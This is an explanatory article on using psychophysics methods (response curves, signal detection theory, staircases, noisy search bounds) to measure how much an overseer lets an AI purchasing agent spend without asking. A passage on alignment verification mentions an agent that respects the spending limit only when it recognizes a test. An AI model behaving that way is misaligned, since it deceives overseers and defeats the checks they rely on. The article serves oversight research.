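# How many human judgments does it take to locate the boundary of acceptable AI behavior?

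## What does it mean to measure the boundary of what an overseer accepts?

An AI purchasing agent finds, chooses and pays for goods on a person's behalf. That person has to decide how much the agent may spend before it must stop and ask. The same problem arises throughout AI oversight. An overseer accepts some actions and rejects others, and the boundary lies somewhere between them. One way to locate it is to show the overseer examples and record the answers. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to graded stimuli such as faint lights and quiet tones, have worked on a problem of this form for more than a century and have procedures that need few answers. It is much less settled whether these procedures work as well for what people accept as for what they perceive.

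An overseer is a person who decides whether an AI system's action is acceptable. A judgment is one decision by the overseer to accept or reject one described or observed action.

The spending limit needs to be set carefully because agents will spend right up to it. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed only one payment task out of 80 and never exceeded a budget. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) gave sixteen somewhat older models shopping tasks with an explicit price ceiling. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models made 91% to 99% of otherwise suitable purchases, with little difference between prices at 12% and 90% of the ceiling. They almost never bought at 120% of the ceiling. Only cautious instructions made them hold back as the price neared the ceiling. So if someone sets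 the limit at $200 but the overseer would accept spending only up to $64, a $190 purchase will probably go through.

The most obvious way to find a person's spending limit is to ask for it. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, run with Visa, 81% of likely users of shopping agents said they would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorization, and 48% would not allow more than $25. A stated limit is easy to collect and a sensible place to start. But it doesn't show how the person would react to actual purchases above or below it. Someone who says $100 may accept $130 for a boiler part and object to $60 for socks. Shimizu and colleagues cite work by Yan in which rules that users wrote themselves did worse than approving each action as it came up. Asking people to judge example purchases takes longer, but it records their reactions directly.

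### The response curve

Suppose the agent may spend some amount without asking, anywhere from $1 to $1,024. These amounts form the severity scale, the quantity that changes from question to question. We count in doublings because a step from $10 to $20 plausibly matters about as much as one from $100 to $200. On this scale, $1 sits at 0, $2 at 1, $64 at 6 and $1,024 at 10. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) made a similar choice, surveying 499 people and modelling the acceptance of crash risk as a logarithmic function of how often crashes happen.

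"Reject" here means that the agent should have asked first. The word needs a definition because people often want three answers rather than two. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let participants choose between "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". A person who uses all three answers has two boundaries, and the purchasing example concerns the lower one, between acting alone and asking first.

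An overseer with a perfectly sharp line would accept every purchase below it and reject every purchase above it. Real answers are messier than that near the line. The response curve gives the probability of a rejection at each point x of the severity scale:

P(reject | x) = g + (1 − g − l) · F((x − a)/s)

Psychophysicists call this the psychometric function, and *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* writes it in the same form for correct answers at different stimulus levels. Its parts are:

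- F is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. Here it is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half at z = 0. Some researchers use the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape.
- a is the boundary, the point where F reaches one half. As long as g and l are equal, it is also where the overseer rejects exactly half the time.
- s is the spread, which sets how gradually the curve rises. With a large s, the answers vary over a wide stretch of the scale.
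- g is the probability of rejecting something plainly fine, and l the probability of accepting something plainly unacceptable. They keep the curve from ever quite reaching 0 or 1.

In the running example the true boundary is $64, so a = 6, and the spread is half a doubling, so s = 0.5. With g and l at zero, the overseer's answers look like this:

| Amount spent without asking | Distance from the boundary, in units of s | Probability of rejection |
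| --- | --- | --- |
| $16 | −4 | 2% |
| $23 | −2.94 | 5% |
| $32 | −2 | 12% |
| $64 | 0 | 50% |
| $128 | +2 | 88% |
| $256 | +4 | 98% |

The stray answers in g and l are mostly lapses, which are answers unrelated to the question, caused by inattention or pressing the wrong key. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes lapses on 2% of trials, split evenly between yes and no, which would put g and l at 1% each. Even that few can distort an estimate. Other answers are also easy to mistake for lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses the word only for errors that persist however easy the question gets, because a mistake on the easiest item in a test may only mean that the test had no easier item. An overseer who rejects a $5 purchase may well mean it. When Shimizu and colleagues had fifteen people judge cases in which the item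 suited the shopper, was returnable and in stock, and had a normal price, the participants still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of their 63 answers. If someone would always rather be asked, their boundary lies below the bottom of the scale, and a larger g would misrepresent it.

The most direct evidence on whether acceptance follows a curve like this comes from moral psychology. In *Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making* (Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2019), participants read a dilemma in which they would kill some people to save others. A screen then showed twelve stick figures divided into killed and saved, and participants had two seconds to answer whether the trade was acceptable. Each person judged eleven possible divisions ten times each, and the researchers fitted S-shaped curves to these 110 judgments. Among the 34 people in the analysis,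 boundaries ranged from one killed for eleven saved to five killed for seven saved. People also took longer to respond near their own boundary, 902 milliseconds on average against 763 further away, as one would expect if those were the hard cases.

Those 110 judgments located one boundary per person, for one kind of dilemma, with the questions spread evenly over the scale. Adaptive procedures are meant to need fewer judgments by choosing each question based on earlier answers. No published study appears to have used one to measure overseers' acceptance of AI behavior, so their usefulness for this purpose is inferred from research on perception.

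Some severity scales have no unit. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) sorted the written answers of 448 Microsoft developers into five ordered levels of AI autonomy, from no role for AI to full automation, to find the highest level each would tolerate for a task. The two most important steps are where AI starts producing work itself and where the developer's sign-off becomes optional. A boundary can be placed between two levels on this scale, but a spread of half a level has no clear meaning because the levels may not be equally far apart.

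### Choosing the point

The boundary depends on which probability of rejection someone picks. By convention it is 50%, which in the example gives $64. The overseer would reject half of the purchases that an agent with that limit makes right at $64. An overseer who fears overspending may prefer the amount that draws a rejection only 5% of the time. Solving F(z) = 0.05 gives z = ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Multiplying by the spread gives −1.47 doublings, so the boundary is at 6 − 1.47 = 4.53, or about $23.

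Whether the 50% point or the 5% point is the right one to use depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Say an unwanted purchase bothers the overseer k times as much as a needless question. Going ahead without asking is then better on average when k · P(reject) < 1 − P(reject), or equivalently when P(reject) < 1/(1 + k). The 50% point suits someone who minds both mistakes equally (k = 1), and the 5% point suits someone who minds the unwanted purchase 19 times as much. Treating k as fixed is a simplification, since an unwanted $500 purchase is presumably worse than an unwanted $30 one.

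The 5% point is also harder to estimate because it depends on the spread, s. If s were a quarter of a doubling, the 5% point would be $38, and if s were a whole doubling, it would be $8, while the 50% point would stay at $64. Finding the cautious limit therefore requires measuring s as well as a. Stray rejections cause a further problem, because the response curve never falls to 5% if g is above 5%. The sensible fix is to define the cautious limit on F, the curve with the stray answers removed.

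Published work can define a threshold one way and calculate it another. Wolff and colleagues describe a person's threshold as the highest ratio of killed to saved that the person accepted at least 80% of the time, but they calculate it as the point where the fitted "yes" and "no" curves cross, which is the 50% point. On the purchasing scale, the first definition would give a threshold of $40 and the second would give $64.

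The 50% can also mean either that half of a panel accepts something or that one person accepts it half the time. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* describes the "50:50" acceptability threshold used in color-matching research as the color difference that half of the observers accept. Asking the same person more questions helps only when the 50% comes from that person's inconsistency. Here the curve describes a single overseer unless stated otherwise.

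### Bias, variance and the right target

If we measured an overseer's $64 boundary a hundred times and the estimates clustered tightly around $90, the procedure would be wrong on average, with a bias of half a doubling. If the estimates centered on $64 but ranged from $20 to $200, the bias would be zero and the variance would be large. On the doubling scale, the expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Extra judgments reduce the variance roughly in inverse proportion to their number, but they don't reduce a bias built into the questions. The number of judgments is therefore informative only once the bias is small.

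A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures the intended thing. Shimizu and colleagues collected shopping judgments from fifteen annotators who played the part of a shopper from a written profile. Even perfectly repeatable answers would therefore describe the line people draw for an imagined self rather than their own. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they did not put the same cases to the same people twice, so the reliability of the judgments is also unknown. Measuring a boundary also assumes that the overseer has a settled one, which is doubtful for some questions.

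### Sensitivity and criterion

Perception researchers target a particular kind of bias, and applying their methods to overseers without recognizing this would be a serious mistake. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which originally described how an observer decides whether a change in voltage is a signal or just noise. The theory separates a yes/no answer into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence or severity the person requires before giving a particular answer, which for an overseer is "reject".

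Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, work through an example with sentences. Of 25 sentences that a linguistic theory predicts to be acceptable, a participant accepts 20, a hit rate of 0.8. Of 25 that it predicts to be unacceptable, the participant accepts 10, a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The inverse of the normal distribution converts these rates to z-scores of 0.842 and −0.253. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the z-scores, 1.095. The criterion (c) is minus half their sum, −0.294, and its negative sign means the participant leans towards answering "acceptable". A stricter participant who accepts 15 of the first group and 5 of the second has the same d′ but a c of +0.294. The two participants distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences equally well but set the boundary in different places.

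In most perception experiments, that difference in where people draw the line is a nuisance. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*. Their participants looked for faint gray circles on a checkerboard that flashed up for 50 milliseconds. A classic staircase makes the next stimulus fainter after correct detections and stronger after a miss, and every trial contains a target. A cautious observer who says "no" when unsure misses more targets, so the contrast rises and the procedure overestimates how much contrast that person needs to see the target. The new version left the circles out of half the trials. After every ten trials, it averaged the hit rate with the rate of correct "no" answers and adjusted the contrast to bring that average towards 70%. A cautious observer still gets fewer hits but also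 gives more correct "no" answers, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average.

With 69 people in the analysis and 200 trials per method, the classic staircase put the threshold at 44 points of screen contrast and the new one put it at 33. The researchers then tested everybody at their estimated thresholds in separate blocks. People were right 71% of the time at the new thresholds, close to the target, and 84% of the time at the classic ones. Under the classic method, 49% of participants scored 90% or more and nobody fell to chance, so the errors were all in the same direction, as they are with a bias. Under the new method, 7% scored 90% or more and 7% fell to chance. These test blocks checked the method's validity. Its reliability was measured in a repeat with 25 other people, which gave a correlation of 0.78 between sessions.

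Some of the gap between 71% and 84% follows from the definitions. The classic rule targets about 70% hits, and a person with 70% hits and 10% false alarms is right 80% of the time overall. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because simulated observers who differed only in their criterion produced the same ranking of methods.

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer feels the severity of a purchase as x plus random noise, and rejects the purchase whenever the total exceeds a. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale s, this reproduces the response curve above exactly, with g and l at zero. The boundary a is then the criterion, and s is the scale of the noise that limits sensitivity. A procedure that removes the criterion to isolate sensitivity would discard the boundary of $64 and keep the noise scale of half a doubling. Its correction also requires responses that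 are known to be errors, such as a "yes" to an empty checkerboard in the laboratory. It can't be applied here, because an overseer who rejects a $30 purchase is being strict, not making an error.

People can notice a difference and still accept it. In *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, half of patients' answers registered a color difference between dental samples at 2.27 on a standard scale, but acceptance did not fall to half until 2.83. For dentists the two points were closer, at 2.29 and 2.41. Acceptance can also depend on who is acting. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports that participants in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, and that when the two were equally safe, lower trust explained the lower acceptance of the self-driving car. Even if that standard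 seems unreasonable, correcting for it would produce a wrong measurement of what these people accept.

Some oversight does resemble the laboratory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Whether an output is inaccurate doesn't depend on the overseer, so one can count hits and false alarms to measure how well the overseer catches errors. The spending limit has no such independent answer unless someone first writes a policy and then tests whether the overseer follows it.

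### Why "which is worse?" does not find the line

The questions so far have all been yes/no, such as whether to accept that an agent spent $90 on headphones without asking. The main alternative is forced choice, in which a person must pick one of two options. In a perception experiment, for example, the screen may flash twice, and the observer has to say which flash contained the target. Guessing gives 50% correct, and a reluctance to say "yes" can't affect the answer. Tarasi and colleagues note that this design removes response bias and also makes the criterion impossible to measure.

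For an overseer, the corresponding question is which of two purchases is worse. In the noise model above, the overseer picks the second purchase when x₂ plus its noise exceeds x₁ plus its noise, so the answer does not depend on the boundary a. Suppose two overseers have the same spread, but one has a boundary at $64 and the other at $256, and both are asked whether $40 or $200 is the worse amount to spend without asking. Both will nearly always pick $200, with exactly the same probability, even though the first would reject the $200 purchase about 96% of the time and the second about 33%. Even a thousand such comparisons would not tell the two overseers apart. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) makes the general point that adding a constant to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so preference data fix an order but not a zero point.

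A forced comparison also doesn't record whether the person found the choice clear, was badly torn, or thought it too trivial to matter, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out. The shopping study gives only modest support to the usual argument for comparisons, that people agree on them more readily. Agreement among its fifteen annotators was about 0.25 on how far the agent may go and about 0.30 on which of two cases needs more caution, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

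Comparisons are still useful for building a severity scale when no natural one exists. An assistant might post a public update, permanently delete an old record or read someone's private messages without being asked, and no unit of measurement ranks these actions by severity. Asking "Which is worse?" can rank them, and accept-or-reject questions can then find where in the ranking acceptance ends. A comparison can also find that point if one of its options never changes. "Would you rather the agent had bought the headphones for $90, or stopped to ask?" is phrased as a forced choice, but because the alternative is always to stop and ask, it is really a yes/no question about the $90 purchase, and the answer again depends on the overseer's criterion for acceptance.

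## What is the smallest number of judgments that could suffice?

The minimum depends mostly on how consistent the overseer is. In the purchasing example, a perfectly consistent overseer could reveal their limit in four judgments. An overseer whose answers vary around $64, as the response curve describes, would have to give dozens for a reasonably precise estimate. Simple formulas give the minimum in each case, which is a useful benchmark for real procedures.

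### An overseer who never wavers

Suppose the overseer accepts every purchase up to $64 and rejects every purchase above it. The scale has eleven levels, doubling from $1 to $1,024, and the task is to find the highest level the overseer accepts. Bisection always asks about the middle of the remaining range. The overseer accepts $32, which rules out the five levels below it, and then rejects $256, which leaves $32, $64 and $128. They then accept $64 and reject $128, which ends the search after four answers.

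Each answer removes about half of the remaining levels, so M levels take log₂(M) answers, rounded up. Eleven levels take four answers, since log₂(11) is 3.46. Working up from $1 one level at a time would have taken eight. Extra precision also requires few additional answers from such an overseer, since ten are enough to find the limit to the nearest dollar anywhere between $1 and $1,024.

### Answers that are wrong at a fixed rate

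Plain bisection can't recover from a mistake. If the overseer mistakenly rejects $32 on the first question, the search never goes above $16 again. With a 10% chance of error on each of four answers, the search ends at the wrong level about a third of the time.

The simplest model of this problem makes each answer wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. A reliable answer to an evenly balanced question carries one bit of information. Errors take away part of that bit, and the amount they take is the entropy of the error rate:

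H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 the entropy H(p) is 0.47, so each answer carries 0.53 bits. Singling out one of M equally likely levels takes log₂(M) bits, which suggests that the search needs about log₂(M)/(1 − H(p)) answers. For eleven levels that is 3.46/0.53, or roughly 7. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the search to sending a message over a noisy line, with the unknown position as the message and each question as one use of the line. On long scales, an average of about log₂(M)/(1 − H(p)) answers is necessary and sufficient to bring the chance of a wrong result toward zero.

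Eleven levels is not a long scale, and 7 is a little optimistic. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved a guarantee in 1974 that holds at any length, which Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give as

(log₂(M) + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

answers on average, where δ is the chance of ending at the wrong level. With δ at 5% this comes to about 21. Gu and Xu's own sharper formula gives about 10, though it is exact only for very large M.

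A crude rule that repeats each bisection question until one answer leads the other by two also needs only about 10 answers. When 10% of answers are wrong, the rule takes 2.4 answers per question on average and picks the wrong side one time in 82. Four questions then take about 10 answers, and the chance of a wrong final level stays below 5%. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a minimum of about 6 answers for that reliability, so a better method could save at most four.

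More sophisticated algorithms need fewer answers than simple repetition only on much longer scales. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) examined two algorithms that Karp and Kleinberg published in 2007, both of which beat repetition in theory. Gretta and Price estimated that the better one would need fewer answers only if the number of levels had about a hundred billion digits. Their own algorithm beat repetition in their experiments on scales of about a thousand levels or more.

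All of these counts assume independent errors. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) deals with errors that can be partly predicted from earlier ones, so that repeating a check doesn't provide fresh evidence. Human overseers are likely to make such errors. Someone who hears the same question about $64 headphones twice in a minute will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, so it is safer to ask about a different item at the same price.

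### Answers that become random near the boundary

A fixed error rate is also unrealistic, because under the response curve the overseer almost never accepts a $1,024 purchase but accepts a $70 purchase nearly half the time. Karp and Kleinberg's model lets the error rate vary by giving each level its own probability of rejection, which never falls as the amounts rise. The search only has to find a place where that probability is within a tolerance ε of the target. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where doses close to the right one also kill close to half.

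The number of answers needed in this model grows in proportion to log(M)/ε², where M is the length of the scale and ε is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number of answers, while lengthening the scale increases it only slightly. In the purchasing example, with a target of 50% and a tolerance of 0.1, any limit between $56 and $74 would count as correct.

These results assume only that the curve never falls. Audiffren (2021) applied the same approach to psychophysics in *Dichotomous Optimistic Search to Quantify Human Perception*, partly because the field's usual methods assume a particular shape for the curve and seldom come with guarantees. If the curve is logistic, though, there is an exact formula for the value of each answer.

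That value is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer narrows down an unknown quantity. Let p now stand for the probability of rejection at the amount in question. Raising the boundary a slightly makes a rejection less likely, and for the logistic curve p changes at the rate −p(1 − p)/s. The answer itself is a weighted coin toss with variance p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

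I = [p(1 − p)/s]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/s²

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(4s²). The most informative question is therefore one the overseer is equally likely to accept or reject. Information from independent answers adds up, so N such answers carry N/(4s²). By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the square root of the information:

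SD(a) ≥ 2s/√N

With a spread of half a doubling, this is 1/√N doublings. The table shows the resulting 95% ranges around $64, along with the ranges for a less consistent overseer.

| Ideal answers | 95% range if s is half a doubling | 95% range if s is one doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | $46 to $90 | $32 to $126 |
| 64 | $54 to $76 | $46 to $90 |
| 100 | $56 to $73 | $49 to $84 |
| 400 | $60 to $68 | $56 to $73 |

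Halving the error takes four times as many answers, whereas the perfectly consistent overseer could halve it with one more answer. An overseer with twice the spread also has to give four times as many answers for the same precision. So it may be worth reducing the spread before asking more questions. If vague descriptions make the answers vary, for example, each purchase could be described more fully.

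*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes that reducing a noisy number to a yes or no loses information, so asking the overseer for more than accept or reject would help, but only modestly at the boundary. If the overseer could report exactly how far over or under the line a purchase felt, noise included, each report would carry 1/(3s²) units of information, only a third more than an ideal yes/no answer. The gain would be much larger away from the boundary, where a yes or no is predictable but a precise report would be just as informative as at the boundary.

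### Why no real procedure gets ideal answers

The 2s/√N bound assumes that every question is exactly at the boundary, which would require already knowing where the boundary is. A question elsewhere provides only 4p(1 − p) times as much information, where p is the probability that the overseer rejects the purchase. At $137, where the overseer rejects 90% of purchases, that is 36%. It falls to 7% at $256 and to about 0.1% at $1,024.

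Treutwein (1995) notes that older testing methods often waste trials on stimuli far from the threshold. Spreading questions evenly over the eleven dollar levels would collect 18% of the information that ideally placed questions would, so it would take five and a half times as many answers to reach the same precision. Wolff and colleagues spread their 110 judgments per person evenly. On the purchasing scale, that many evenly spread judgments would provide about as much information as 20 ideally placed ones.

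Adaptive procedures such as staircases, QUEST and the psi method waste fewer judgments because they move their questions towards the boundary as the answers come in. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (Kujala, 2016) proves that always asking the question with the greatest expected information gain achieves the best possible precision in the long run. A similar result holds when questions differ in cost and the procedure maximizes expected information per unit of cost. Neither result guarantees much about the first twenty answers, some of which are needed to find roughly where the boundary is.

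The bound is also only a rough guide for so few answers. It applies to unbiased estimates that use no prior knowledge, and an estimate that starts from a good guess about where people's limits lie can do better. Careless answers have the opposite effect, because they make the other answers less informative and so increase the number needed.

### The cautious limit costs about five times as much

The cautious limit is the 5% point, $23 in the example. It lies at a − 2.94s, so an error in the estimated spread, s, shifts it by almost three times as much. If the estimate of s is too large by 0.1 doublings, the limit is too low by 0.29 doublings, at about $19.

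Questions at $64 are best for finding the boundary, but they give no information about s, because the overseer rejects half of the purchases at that price whether the spread is narrow or wide. If the rough shape of the curve were already known, the best plan for estimating the 5% point would put about nine in ten questions at $28, where the overseer rejects 8% of purchases, and the rest at $147, where they reject 92%. Even then, the standard deviation of the estimate would be at least 4.4s/√N, compared with 2s/√N for the boundary.

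The number of answers needed rises with the square of the ratio of those two figures, so it is almost five times as high. A hundred ideally placed questions would put the cautious limit between about $17 and $31, and sixteen would put it between $11 and $49. With few judgments, it may be better to measure the 50% point and set the agent's limit a fixed distance below it. That distance would be a guess about the spread and should be stated as one.

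### Yes/no answers carry more than forced choices

Because guessing is right half the time in a two-way forced choice, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5 + 0.5F, where F is the same S-shaped function as before. Repeating the Fisher calculation for this curve gives

I = F²(1 − F) / ((1 + F) · s²)

A forced-choice answer carries at most 0.090/s² of information, at the stimulus level where observers are right 81% of the time. An ideal yes/no answer carries 0.25/s², about 2.8 times as much. Forced-choice answers carry less because observers can be right by guessing, without seeing the target. A forced-choice experiment would need about 44 answers to match the precision of 16 ideal yes/no answers.

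This comparison matters when applying trial counts from perception research. If an experiment with a 50% guess rate needed 100 trials, a yes/no procedure with the same spread and equally well placed questions might need fewer than 40. Equal spread is a big assumption, because nobody has shown that people's judgments of spending are as consistent as their judgments of contrast.

### Checking an agent against a known limit

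Checking whether an agent respects the overseer's boundary can take far fewer questions than locating that boundary. If the limit is $64 and the agent is perfectly consistent, two tests are enough to check the agent closely. It should buy at $60 without asking, and stop and ask at $70. Finding an unknown limit to the same precision would take a full search.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this contrast. It describes values by a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation (or state) an agent can be in. For the number of experiments needed to learn an unknown reward function, it cites *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). The method in that paper first finds the agent's best and worst states. In every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between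 staying put and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. It uses bisection to find the odds at which the agent switches, which reveal how much the agent values that state. The searches for all states run in parallel, so the number of experiments is proportional to log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε.

A tester who knows the correct values can skip the search. Brown and colleagues' test uses two artificial environments that offer the same choice between staying and gambling. The odds are set so that, by the tester's values, gambling is slightly worse than staying in every state of the first environment and slightly better in every state of the second. An agent that always stays in the first and always gambles in the second must have nearly the same values as the tester. The test needs two queries, no matter how many states there are or how closely the values must match.

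The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The tester knows their own reward function exactly.
- The agent is rational, in the sense that it always acts optimally for some reward function.
- The tester can build any environment. Amin and Singh, whose result needs the same power, call it unrealistic.
- Each query returns the agent's complete policy, meaning its choice in every state. One query about a thousand states therefore contains a thousand answers.

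The first assumption matters most here because, for a spending limit, it means the overseer's boundary is already known. The two-query test therefore does not reduce the number of judgments needed to find that boundary.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only watch individual actions cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of them, because an agent that acts partly at random may happen to act correctly every time. The tester can only check alignment statistically. An agent that breaks the limit on 1% of purchases would pass 50 independent tests about 60% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a violation. These tests need no human judgments, since a program can compare each price with the limit.

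More tests of the same kind may not settle the question. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that behavioral evidence can't distinguish between two hypotheses about an agent if both predict exactly the same observations. For example, an agent that respects the $64 limit only when it recognizes a test would produce the same test record as one that always respects it.

Brown and colleagues also tried the harder case, in which the human can't write down a reward function and the tester has to infer it from the human's choices. In a driving simulation, a simulated human compared pairs of drives, and an algorithm turned the answers into a test for other agents. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and accuracy improved little beyond 50 comparisons. One perfect test kept only six of the 100 questions that the simulated human had answered, so learning the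 values took far more effort than checking the agents. A pilot with the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy on a set of agents chosen so that about half were aligned.

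## How do staircases, QUEST and psi choose the next question?

Adaptive procedures differ in how they use earlier answers to choose the next question. A staircase moves up or down by a step after each answer. QUEST and the psi method keep a probability for every possible boundary and use them to calculate the next question. All three are meant to improve on an older method that doesn't adapt.

### A fixed list of questions

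In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses the levels in advance, asks about each many times in random order, and fits a response curve to the share of rejections at each level. Shen and colleagues (2014) trace the method to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics. Wolff and colleagues used it for their moral dilemmas.

Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the list cover roughly the 10% to 90% points of the curve. For the purchasing agent's overseer, that means $30 to $137. Choosing this range requires a fair idea of where the boundary is, so the method often needs a preliminary experiment. Levitt adds that pooling all the answers hides any change during the session, and that small samples give unreliable estimates of the spread. The method's advantage is that the answers cover enough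 of the scale to show whether the response curve has the expected shape, which adaptive procedures mostly assume.

A quicker approach, the method of limits, is to start with a small amount and raise it until the overseer objects. The estimate is the midpoint between the last two amounts. Levitt warns that it can be badly biased, depending on the starting point and the step size. If the purchasing agent's test starts at $1 and the amount doubles each time, the estimates average about $57 (on the doubling scale), close to the true $64. With steps of a quarter of a doubling, the average falls to about $40, because smaller steps give the overseer more chances to reject something below $64, and the first rejection ends the test.

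### The staircase

A staircase continues after the first rejection. Each time the overseer accepts, the next amount goes up by one step, and each time the overseer rejects, it goes down by one step. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described this rule in 1948 for testing explosives. If a sample went off, the next one received a weaker shock, and if it didn't, a stronger one.

Here is an invented run with steps of one doubling, starting at $16. Each question would describe a different item.

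| Question | Amount | Answer | Reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $16 | accept | |
| 2 | $32 | accept | |
| 3 | $64 | reject | yes |
| 4 | $32 | accept | yes |
| 5 | $64 | accept | |
| 6 | $128 | reject | yes |
| 7 | $64 | reject | |
| 8 | $32 | accept | yes |
| 9 | $64 | reject | yes |
| 10 | $32 | accept | yes |

A reversal is a question after which the staircase changes direction. The usual estimate is the average of the reversals. In doublings, the reversals are 6, 5, 7, 5, 6 and 5, which average 5.67, or $51. Levitt recommends averaging an even number of reversals so that peaks and valleys balance. He reports that with fewer than 30 trials, this average was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method.

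The same answers can be averaged in other ways. Dixon and Mood averaged the levels that produced the rarer answer and shifted the result by half a step. The four rejections here average 6.25 doublings, and subtracting half a step gives 5.75, or $54. In *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, a message to a mailing list of hearing researchers, Kaernbach (2009) prefers to average every level after the early reversals, including the level that would have come next. Averaging from question 4 onwards, including the $64 that would have come eleventh, also gives $54. The choice matters little here, since an estimate from even ten ideally placed answers would have a standard deviation of about a third of a doubling.

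The staircase never settles on a single amount, but it stays near the boundary. In the long run, 44% of its questions would be at $64, 50% at $32 or $128, and nearly all the rest at $16 or $256. Those questions provide about 65% of the information that ideal ones would, compared with 18% for questions spread evenly over the scale. Half-doubling steps would raise the 65% to 80%.

### Step size, starting point and stopping rule

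Small steps take longer to reach the boundary but keep the questions close to it afterward. One solution is to start with large steps and shrink them. Robbins and Monro proposed in 1951 that the step on trial n should be a constant divided by n. According to Levitt, the best constant is one half divided by the slope of the response curve at the boundary. The slope of the logistic curve there is 1/(4s), so the nth step should be 2s/n. If the spread s is half a doubling, the steps are one doubling, then a half, then a third, and so on. In the long run, this rule achieves a precision of 2s/√N, the limit for ideal questions.

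The rule becomes very inefficient if the first step is too small. Levitt reports that a first step of twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one of half the best size reduces it by nearly 100%, because the later steps are too short to correct an early error. A bad starting point can also make the search slow, even with the right constant. If the search started at $1 and the overseer accepted everything below $64, it would need more than 200 answers to get there, because steps of 1 doubling, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on add up slowly.

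Most experimenters therefore shrink the steps only a few times. Soranzo and Grassi (2014), in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, describe a common laboratory schedule with large steps for the first four reversals and smaller ones for the last eight to twelve. Kaernbach halves the step after the second reversal and again after the fourth, then keeps it fixed, because real response curves fluctuate and a staircase with tiny steps can't follow them. Levitt also suggests asking people how confident they are and taking a larger step after a confident answer. That seems well suited to overseers, who can easily say that a $500 purchase was far beyond what they would accept.

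The first question should sit at the best available guess of the boundary. An error in that guess tends to pull the estimate towards the starting point, especially in a short run. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) simulated staircases that began at three times the true threshold and found that runs with too few reversals overestimated it. An interview that opened with $1,000 purchases could likewise make an overseer look more permissive than they are. Running two staircases, one from each end of the scale, and mixing their questions at random can reveal this bias. If the two end far apart, they need more questions.

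Levitt recommends stopping after at least six or eight reversals, and Kaernbach uses up to 16. One advantage of counting reversals instead of answers is that a staircase that starts far from the boundary uses many answers before its first reversal. But a fixed number of reversals doesn't guarantee any particular precision.

### Staircases that aim below 50%

The ordinary staircase finds the 50% point because it is only in balance where acceptance and rejection are equally likely. Levitt's transformed rules move that balance. Suppose the amount rises only after two acceptances in a row but falls after any rejection. If q is the probability of acceptance at the current amount, then:

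- The probability of a rise is q².
- The probability of a fall is (1 − q) + q(1 − q), which equals 1 − q². The overseer either rejects at once or accepts and then rejects.

These are equal when q² = 0.5, so q = 0.707. Requiring three acceptances gives q³ = 0.5, so q = 0.794. Perception researchers commonly use the same 70.7% and 79.4% targets, with correct detections in place of acceptances. For an overseer, they correspond to rejection rates of 29.3% and 20.6%.

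| Acceptances in a row before a rise | Rejection rate at balance | Amount in the example | Average answers per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $64 | 1 |
| 2 | 29.3% | $47 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 20.6% | $40 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 15.9% | $36 | 3.1 |
| 13 | 5.2% | $23 | 9.6 |

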